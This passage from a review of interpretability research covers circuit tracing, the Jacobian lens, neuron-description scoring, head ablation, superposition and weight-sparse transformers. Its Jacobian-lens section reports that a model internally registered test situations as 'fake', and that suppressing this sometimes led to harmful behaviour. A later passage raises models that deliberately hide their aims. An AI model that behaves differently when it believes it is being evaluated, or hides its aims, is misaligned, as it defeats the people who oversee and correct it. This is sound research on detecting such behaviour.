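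Haiku therefore combines rules of thumb, whereas the small addition network used a single formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark separately found evidence that language models represent numbers on circles and add them by something like the Clock method. Ameisen and colleagues consider this finding broadly compatible with their two paths, but some important features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, do not fit the circular description.

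Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement, not a measurement, and they presented the cases that worked. They say that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Coverage can also be partial within a single behaviour. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words often become active before it starts the second line, and activating different ones changes how the line ends. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

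Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method succeeds, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours, although checking it takes longer. This suggests that some mechanisms in a large model take little effort to explain once the tools exist. However, the evidence covers only the minority of prompts on which the method succeeded.

### Reading the words a model might say

The most discussed result of 2026 takes a different approach. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that a model is ready to put into words. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change alters the final stream at that position and at later positions, and so alters which words the model is likely to produce. Gurnee and colleagues averaged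 this effect over positions and over a thousand varied prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The resulting tool, the Jacobian lens, multiplies the activity at some layer by $J_\ell$ and passes the result through the model's normal output step, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over contexts picks out the words that the activity generally disposes the model to produce, rather than those it causes in one context.

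The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and then "done". In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared when the model detected that the situation was a test. Ablating the activity corresponding to these words sometimes led to harmful behaviour the model had not shown before.

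At any moment, only a few of these word directions are strongly active. The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the activity that small combinations of these directions can describe. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes how some of the published findings answer questions from outside reviewers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

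The lens covers a much wider range of prompts than a circuit for choosing names, but it explains less about each one. It can show that a concept is present and that later steps use it, but not which heads and neurons produced it. Its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Most of the model's features, and much of the routine processing that makes fluent language possible, lie outside the J-space.

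### Local explanations with known gaps

The percentages in these studies measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the explanations. The 87% for GPT-2 small is a share of the gap between two names' scores, measured with the MLP blocks left running. The 80% for Chinchilla is a share of the direct contributions to four letters' scores and excludes everything that fed into those contributions. The 21.7% for Haiku is an error in imitating MLP blocks and gives little indication of how many behaviours anyone understands.

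Several of these results meet the least demanding of the three standards, which is to answer a practical question. Researchers predicted that a second "Mary" would mislead GPT-2 small, changed Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento, and found signs that Sonnet 4.5 was treating a test as a test. They could check each claim by changing the model or its input and observing what the model did.

The accounts of induction, name-picking and the two-step route to Austin come close to the standard of a local explanation. Each identifies parts and their roles, and has held up in experiments that could have refuted it. But the name-picking account fails its hardest completeness test and leaves out the MLP blocks. The route to Austin runs alongside a shortcut and depends on attention that the graph does not explain. The Chinchilla result is weaker because it explains only the last steps and because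 its interpretation of the correct-letter heads holds only partly when the labels change.

None of these results fully explains a model, because none derives the model's accuracy from its weights. By that measure, ARC's 32-parameter network is better explained than any language model. Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also think it unclear whether current methods can catch the most serious failures, such as a model that deliberately hides its aims. A local explanation offers limited reassurance about such failures, because the harmful behaviour may depend on a mechanism that nobody has examined.

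## Parameter count set against measured interpretability

Researchers have found mechanisms in both GPT-2 small and the far larger Chinchilla. But they studied different behaviours with different tests, so the two results do not show how the difficulty of finding mechanisms changes with size. Finding that out requires applying the same measurement to networks of several sizes. A few groups have done this, and their answers depend heavily on what they measured.

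Some studies measured the readability of single units, or how well a person or program can predict when a neuron will be active after seeing examples or a description. Others ablated parts until the network failed, to count how few parts a behaviour needs. A few measured coverage, the share of a network's output that an explanation accounts for. A network can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. If every neuron responded to one obvious property but each behaviour needed ten thousand neurons, the units would be readable but the behaviours would be very hard to trace. A behaviour could also depend on a single attention head whose role nobody can work out.

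### Asking people to predict a neuron

If larger networks pack their features less tightly, as *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* conjectures, their units should be easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks that classify photographs. The smallest and oldest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images.

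For each unit, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then judged which of two new images activates it more. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units, and based their main results on the 76,000 responses that passed every quality check.

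With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise what a unit responds to, they recognised it in about 60% of trials, since $0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8$. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and none was large enough to matter in practice. The newest designs did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet. With artificial images that a program had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, scores were lower for every network and tended to be lowest for the networks that classified photographs most accurately.

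Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the ones that activate the unit most and least in the whole collection, which makes the choice as easy as possible. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Scores dropped sharply, and with artificial examples they fell close to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most, but much less about how it responds to other images.

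These results are evidence against the idea that size makes units more readable, but weaker evidence that size has no effect. The nine networks also differ in design, so the newer designs could have made units harder to read and cancelled a benefit from size. WideResNet-50 is mainly a wider version of ResNet-50, so comparing those two isolates size better, and they showed no meaningful difference either. Training mattered more in one case. A ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images has the same number of parameters as the ordinary version, but it scored significantly better with artificial examples than every other network except GoogLeNet.

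The experiment also assumes that features are represented by individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the test would miss any clear features that the larger networks spread across many units.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. The score also ranks the networks in the same order as the human results, according to the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

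### Asking a language model to describe neurons

The strongest evidence that readability falls with size comes from language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in place of human participants. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the procedure. GPT-4 reads the 20 text excerpts, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most and writes a short description. A second copy uses only this description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

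Bills and colleagues also defined a stricter score, which uses intervention. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the predicted activity and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved. If $D_{\text{predicted}}$ is this change, and $D_{\text{average}}$ is the change when the neuron is fixed at its average activity, the score is

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{average}}}.$$

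A perfect description scores 1, and one no more useful than the average scores 0. Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation because this test takes a lot of computation.

Bills and colleagues published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and scores were lower for neurons in later layers than in earlier ones. The researchers also described neurons in models of different sizes, and Atkinson and Feucht report that scores "plummet" as the model being described grows. We would expect this decline if opacity increased with parameter count.

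However, several things change along with the parameter count. Larger models usually have more layers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* suggests that the difficulty of later layers may explain part of the decline. Some neurons may also have scored badly because they were too hard for GPT-4 to describe, since it wrote worse descriptions than people did. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that changing the activation function, the fixed nonlinear step inside each neuron, raised the scores, which suggests that readability can change without a change in size.

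Neurons may also be the wrong unit to interpret. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. The descriptions of these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The scores are correlations, and squaring them shows that the descriptions accounted for about 52% of the variation along the chosen directions and 2% in the neurons. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the directions were chosen for their high scores. Still, it shows that a layer whose neurons are hard to describe can contain combinations that are much easier to describe.

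Later research supports this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoder features score higher for interpretability than neurons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are several times larger than GPT-2 XL. But these two models are nearly the same size, so we cannot tell from this result whether autoencoder features also become less readable as models grow. The paper also reports that using a larger model to write the feature descriptions helps only up to a point.

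A network's design can affect its interpretability even when its size is fixed. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) compares GPT-2 with CRATE, a transformer variant designed to be easier to interpret. CRATE's neurons scored higher for interpretability on average at every size tested, and their scores varied less between layers. This suggests that parameter count is not the main reason neurons are hard to interpret.

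A description can also score highly because it predicts a neuron's activity reasonably well, yet fail a causal test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented. Suppose a description says a neuron represents years, and the model completes "The year after 1999 is" with "2000". If the description is right, copying in the neuron's activity from a sentence about another year should change the answer.

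Describing units has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. This makes a large number of units much less of an obstacle, but it doesn't help with units that have no good short description.

### Counting the heads that carry a behaviour

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) measures how concentrated a behaviour is by ablating attention heads, from most to least important, until performance on a task has dropped by 80%. A low count of ablated heads means that a few heads carry the behaviour. The paper compares three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

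The families differ in their type of attention. Besides a query and a key for each token, a head computes a value, which is the information it copies if the query and key match. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{\text{kv}}$ shared sets, the number of heads in each group is

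$$r = \frac{h}{n_{\text{kv}}}.$$

Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 shared sets of keys and values, so $r = 7$. Designers adopted this arrangement to save memory, because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

The tasks were the name task from GPT-2 small, copying from repeated random sequences (induction), and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For the facts column below, Venkatesh tested each family on the facts that all three of its models could recall.

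| Model | Query heads silenced per ablation | Names | Induction | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention predicts concentration better than size does. Disabling factual recall takes one ablation in Qwen2.5-7B but 50 in Pythia-1.4B, which is a fifth of its size. He points out that most of the largest deployed models use grouped-query attention or something similar, so they may be easier to study than researchers assume.

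But one ablation disables more heads in Qwen than in Pythia. In Qwen it removes a set of values shared by a group of query heads, which disables the whole group, as Venkatesh notes in an appendix. If we multiply Qwen's counts by its group sizes, it loses 7, 6 and 7 query heads on the name task, more than Pythia's 5, 2 and 3. On induction, six ablations could disable up to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and up to 42 in the 7B model, so Qwen's advantage over Pythia may disappear there too. The advantage remains clear only for facts, where Qwen loses 6 or 7 query heads and Pythia loses 50 or more.

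In the two larger Qwen models, the group of heads whose removal does the most damage on both names and facts is in layer 0, the first attention layer, whose output is available to every later layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 does the most damage on both tasks. In the 7B model, head 1 does the most damage on names and head 0 on facts, but both belong to the same group of seven heads, which share their values. A group that is essential for two such different tasks may be essential for nearly everything the model does, so the damage from removing it does not show that it selects the right name or fact.

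As a control for the name task, Venkatesh ablated a randomly chosen head in a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that the model can do without that head, but not that the layer-0 group is specific to names or facts. He did not test whether the damaged models could still predict ordinary text, which would have helped to distinguish damage to a specific mechanism from damage to the whole model. In GPT-2 small, too, the first MLP block was the only one the name task required. Until someone tests the damaged Qwen models on ordinary text, the 1s in the Qwen rows are weak evidence that Qwen's mechanisms for names and facts are compact.

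The study has other limits. It is a single-author preprint, and the two model families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method as well as in attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without grouped-query attention, could isolate its effect. The text also gives eight ablations for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, while the results table gives one. The discrepancy affects a main finding, because Venkatesh describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which recall depends on a single bottleneck. If the table is right, the number of ablations did not change, although the critical head moved from layer 4 to layer 0.

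Comparing models within a family avoids most of these problems, and here size has no consistent effect. On the names task, the Pythia head counts go from 5 to 2 to 3 as the models get larger. Pythia-160M cannot do the induction task, so its count of "over 20" is not evidence about concentration. The other two models need 22 and 28 heads, a modest rise for a fivefold increase in parameters. As a share of all heads, the count falls from 5.7% to 2.7%.

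For facts, even the direction of the trend with size depends on the choice of questions. On the 84 facts that all three Pythia models know, the largest model needs 93 ablations. When Venkatesh instead tested each model on every fact it knew, the counts fell with size, from 135 to 36 to 4. The largest model therefore looks more than twenty times as concentrated on the full list of facts it knows as on the shared list. With so much variation from the questions alone, three model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

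A low count is not an explanation either, because it locates a weak point without showing what the heads there compute, a gap that Lieberum and colleagues also encountered in Chinchilla. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) gives standard and grouped-query attention the same interpretability score, 6 out of 10. But this is one person's rating, based mainly on how many tools and theories exist for each design, so it does little to settle the question.

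### A model built to be measured

The most optimistic result comes from models trained to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, work at Guide Labs, which developed the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B. They inserted a concept module between the end of the transformer and the step that produces words. It rewrites the transformer's final activity as a sum,

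$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ comes from about 33,000 known concepts, which software labelled in the training text. $\hat{u}$ comes from unknown concepts that the model learns without labels, and the remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever both miss. Since the last step only multiplies and adds, the score of every possible next token splits exactly into a contribution from each part.

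Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model with this module, over a thousandfold range of computation. One predicts the next token in the usual way, and the other fills in masked tokens. They followed four metrics. Concept loss measures how well the module detects known concepts in new text. Independence loss measures the overlap between the known and unknown parts. For alignment, a language model judges on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the tokens that a concept promotes fit its label. The fourth metric, concept contribution, is a measure of coverage. If $W_y$ is the list of weights that turns the final activity into a score for token $y$, it is the average of

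$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}.$$

All four metrics improved with more computation in both kinds of model. Madsen and colleagues then used the small models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, once from total computation alone and once from parameters and training tokens separately.

| Metric | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
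|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Most of the predictions are close. The exception is independence loss, where the finished model did better than one prediction and much worse than the other.

The separate fit distinguishes the effect of parameters from that of training. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Madsen and colleagues found that, within each budget, the larger models detected concepts more accurately and kept the known and unknown parts further apart. Alignment depended mostly on the number of training tokens. On two of the four metrics, more parameters went with better interpretability, the opposite of what we would expect if opacity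 grew with parameter count.

But Guide Labs both built the model and chose the metrics. Three of the metrics closely track quantities that training was designed to improve, so their improvement with scale resembles the ordinary fall in a model's prediction error. Alignment is more independent because training doesn't directly reward it, but a language model judges it.

Concept contribution is also less informative than it sounds. It counts the unknown concepts as explained, although nobody has labelled them, and training pushes the unknown part to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out. A model could therefore score close to 1 while people understood little of what drives its output. Madsen and colleagues point out that removing the remainder would raise the score to exactly 1 by construction. Because the module comes after the transformer's last layer, the metric does not measure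 how well people understand the way earlier layers arrive at a concept.

The trend may also look steeper than it is. Models of all sizes used the same list of concepts, so the module made up about 89% of the smallest models, which had 10 million parameters, but only about 4% of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say this held back the smallest models' language performance. It might also have lowered their interpretability scores.

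Training the large model revealed two problems that the small models had not shown. In the last third of the main run, independence loss rose sharply, to about 2.7, which means that the known and unknown parts were becoming entangled. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two of their training schedules. When they tried to steer the model at this stage by strengthening a chosen concept, about a third of the concepts never became active. They trained the model further to address both problems, and the table gives the values for the finished model. The episode shows that metrics can be reassuring even when some concepts do not work as controls.

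Other researchers report that models designed for interpretability benefit from size. In *Weight-sparse transformers*, discussed in the next section, larger models offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also includes scaling results, but its models have only five layers and learned from simple children's stories, so they have far less knowledge and reasoning ability than a commercial model.

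### What size predicts

The number of parameters roughly indicates how many units there are to examine. GoogLeNet has about 7,000 neurons and GPT-2 XL has 307,200. The total work of describing every unit therefore tends to grow with the network, even though each description now takes very little work with software.

Together, the studies do not show the fairly steady rise in difficulty we would expect if parameter count also determined how hard each unit or mechanism is to understand. Only Bills and colleagues found a clear rise, and they measured single neurons, which often combine several features. People found the units of large vision networks about as readable as those of small ones. In the Pythia results, the direction of the trend depends on the task and the choice of facts. The Guide Labs models improve with size, but on metrics that their training was built to favour. Design and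 training also changed readability in networks of equal size.

These results indicate that parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a single mechanism is to explain, but they cannot rule out a moderate effect. The vision networks differ in size by a factor of only 13 and the Pythia models by a factor of 43, whereas a billion-parameter transformer is more than two million times the size of the 432-parameter network that ARC could not explain. The studies also used proxies for effort, and none measured how long a competent researcher takes to explain comparable mechanisms in a small model and a large one.

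Even if that time were the same at every size, the gap Barez and colleagues warn about would widen if larger models acquired new mechanisms faster than researchers could explain them.

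## Entanglement: how far parts can be understood one at a time

Networks of equal size can differ in how easy their mechanisms are to explain, so something other than parameter count must affect the difficulty. One candidate is entanglement, which prevents an investigator from understanding the parts one at a time.

### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon described the opposite of entanglement in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups, with strong interactions within groups and weak ones between them. His example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours, but takes days to even out between rooms. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next hour, one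 can ignore the other rooms. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

Grouping reduces the work of understanding a system even if the number of parts stays the same. Ten parts that all interact form 45 pairs to check. If the same ten parts form two separate groups of five, each group has 10 pairs, so the total is 20. In general, $N$ parts in separate groups of $g$ have

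$$\frac{N(g-1)}{2} \quad\text{pairs to check.}$$

With groups of five, a thousand parts have 2,000 such pairs instead of 499,500, and the work grows only in proportion to the system's size. Grouping reduces the work even more if the investigator has to consider more than two parts at once. Ten interacting parts can be switched on or off in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, but if they form two separate groups of five, the investigator has to try only $2 \times 2^5 = 64$.

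In Simon's systems, the 25 pairs that link the two groups still interact weakly. Whether an investigator can ignore these interactions depends on the standard of understanding they want to meet. ARC could neglect weak connections when it described neurons in its 432-parameter network, but not when it tried to estimate the network's accuracy.

Ablation offers a way to measure entanglement. Let $L(S)$ be the performance a network loses when someone ablates the set of parts $S$. The interaction between parts $i$ and $j$ is

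$$I_{ij} = L(\{i,j\}) - L(\{i\}) - L(\{j\}),$$

which is zero if the two losses simply add up. For a whole system, one can divide the parts into groups of a manageable size and calculate how much of the interaction falls between groups:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\text{between groups}} |I_{ij}|}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}} |I_{ij}|}.$$

The entanglement is the smallest value of $E$ that any division gives. Ten parts that form two separate groups of five have $E = 0$. If all ten parts interact equally, every division into two groups of five gives $E = 25/45 \approx 0.56$. The number of parts does not determine $E$, so a large system can have a lower value than a small one.

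Calculating $E$ takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. A wiring diagram can't safely replace the calculation, since Thompson's grey cells influenced a circuit even though no connected path linked them to it. Researchers therefore mostly rely on indirect signs, such as the size of a minimal circuit, which is the smallest set of parts that still performs a behaviour when everything else is ablated.

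### Parts that replace one another

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which other parts take over after an ablation. Self-repair is a form of entanglement, since a head's contribution depends on whether other heads are working. Suppose either of two heads can supply an answer worth 3 points. Ablating one leaves the score unchanged, but ablating both lowers it by 3, so their interaction is $3 - 0 - 0 = 3$. An investigator who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If three heads could each supply the answer, testing every pair would also miss them.

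Self-repair also occurs outside the name task. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that when they ablated one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a later layer often compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda then ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text. They found self-repair in all of the models, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected.

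Some self-repair doesn't require any part of the model to detect the damage. Before a transformer scores the possible next words, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If ablating a head shrinks the stream from size 10 to size 8, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains by 25%, including the other evidence for the right word.

An ablation measures how well a network does without a part, which can differ from what the part did in the intact network. It can understate the part's importance or overstate it. In grouped-query attention, for example, one ablation can disable several heads at once and make a single head look indispensable.

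### Superposition

Superposition, the storing of more features than a network has neurons, is another source of entanglement. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic produced it in a network small enough to draw. The network receives a list $x$ of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list $h$, and tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b).$$

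The network had five features to store and room for only two numbers in $h$. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones separately and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. Arrows two corners apart overlap by $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. Label the features A to E in order round the pentagon. If only A is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying the ReLU leaves only A, at 0.69. But if A and C are both active with strength 1, each reads $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, while B reads $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only B remains, even though A and C are the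 active features.

Such collisions are rare if the features are rare. If each of the five is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together about 8% of the time. At 1%, this falls to about 0.1%. The network can store more features this way, with occasional errors. But it also becomes harder to explain, because the meaning of a reading for B depends on whether A and C are active.

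The toy network suggests one reason for and one against the conjecture that larger networks are easier to interpret. If $h$ had five numbers, each feature could have its own, and the interference would disappear. But the network dropped features when $h$ was too small, so it might first use any extra numbers to store those. Superposition decreases only if a network's capacity grows faster than the number of features worth storing.

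*Sparse Transformer*, by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, provides some evidence from real text. They trained small language models on children's stories. In some of the models, only the 8 most active neurons in a layer could pass on their output. To measure how readable a neuron was, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it and then use the description to judge whether the neuron was active in new excerpts. Guessing would be right half the time.

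| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 56.5% |
| Ordinary, medium | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, wide | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Only 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Readability rose with width while the training text stayed the same, as we would expect if extra neurons reduce superposition. The rise is modest for a 32-fold increase in neurons, and the uncertainty ranges of adjacent rows overlap. Limiting the number of active neurons improved readability much more, without changing the model's size. The limited model predicted text about as well as the medium one, and so somewhat worse than the wide one.

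The researchers then compressed one layer of the limited model into an ordinary layer with an eighth as many neurons. They trained the smaller layer only to imitate the larger one, and measured which neurons in the two layers tended to be active together. Each original neuron's activity was associated mostly with about 20 of the new neurons, but each new neuron was associated with about 150 of the originals. One new neuron responded to words for body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. An investigator following a single feature through the compressed layer would have to examine about 20 neurons, each of which also serves many other features.

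Superposition and entanglement are still different properties. If the five features in the pentagon never occurred together, they would share two numbers without interfering. Conversely, a network could give every feature its own neuron but connect each neuron to all the others, and labeling every part would then bring one no closer to understanding how the parts work together. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum comment, similarly distinguishes having few features active at once from having few interactions between them. A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep few features active. Setting most of a network's weights to zero is a direct way to limit the interactions.

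### Forcing most weights to zero

A test of whether entanglement causes opacity would change the entanglement and hold everything else constant. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI came fairly close in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained transformers on Python code in the usual way, but after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, from all of them to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the neurons and channels to be active at once.

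To compare circuits, they wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program learned which parts to keep and fixed the rest at their average activity over the training data. The parts, or nodes, were single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The program searched for the smallest circuit whose loss on the task was at most 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

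The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Performance on the task collapsed when only the circuit was ablated, so the small circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

They also made the sparse models wider while keeping the number of layers and nonzero weights fixed. The wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. One reason may be that each neuron has fewer connections. For example, a million nonzero weights would give 10,000 neurons an average of 100 each, but 40,000 neurons only 25. Entanglement explains the result better than parameter count does. If parameter count caused opacity, adding parameters should not have made the circuits easier to understand. If only nonzero weights count as parameters, that count did not change, so it cannot explain the improvement.

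### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the researchers explain all of them. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string is about to end, a later attention head looks for the position where the first neuron was active. It copies the second neuron's value from there, and the sign of that value decides which closing mark the model predicts.

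The attention head uses the first neuron as its key, which determines where it attends, and the second as its value, which determines what it copies. The head's query hardly varies, and replacing it with a constant barely changed the model's loss on ordinary code.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 roughly measure how much the components also take part in other computations. Sparse training reduces entanglement but does not remove it, and other circuits were less separate than this one. The circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two needs only 4 edges in simplified form, but its main channels have 283. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

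The extracted bracket circuit nevertheless led to a prediction about the whole model. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. If a nested list is long enough, the model should therefore treat it as if it were not nested. The whole model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

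### How far to trust the small circuits

People may not understand a circuit even if it is small. Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. That is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about the other 17 tasks. They also acknowledge that a feature is sometimes spread over several nodes, particularly in the more complex circuits.

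A more serious problem is that pruning may find a circuit the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with simple English sentences. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes. So extracting a small, accurate circuit does not prove that the model contained it as a working unit.

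Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit could solve this by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Both methods work if the two names always differ in gender, as they did in the examples used for pruning. With two male names, the second method wrongly gives "her". The full model got 81% of such cases right, but many of the extracted circuits got almost none because they used the second method, which cannot explain the full model's behaviour.

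Pruning can go wrong like this in at least two ways. A commenter on Drori's post points out that an optimiser can remove several important parts whose effects cancel out. The rescaling that produces self-repair can also help a pruned circuit by amplifying a weak signal once most of the stream is gone. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits needed many more nodes. The commenter suggests ablating random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the remaining parts, so that a circuit's performance cannot depend on one convenient combination.

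Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. The post does not refute the 16-fold difference either, partly because Drori replaced ablated activity with zero, while Gao and colleagues used the average. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have had about 100 nodes for the simple task of choosing a pronoun. The comparison between sparse and dense models needs repeating with a stricter pruning method. Until then, the best evidence for Gao and colleagues' explanations is that the bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model.

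The choice of tasks is less of a worry because similar results exist outside Python. Korznikov and colleagues extracted circuits for 15 prompts from children's stories, and 14 of them reproduced at least 95% of the model's confidence in the right word, with a median of 12 neurons. But these prompts are also simple, and the extraction again relied on ablating everything outside the circuit. Neither these results nor the Python ones show that a circuit for a long chain of reasoning would separate as neatly as one for closing a string.

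### One weight at a time

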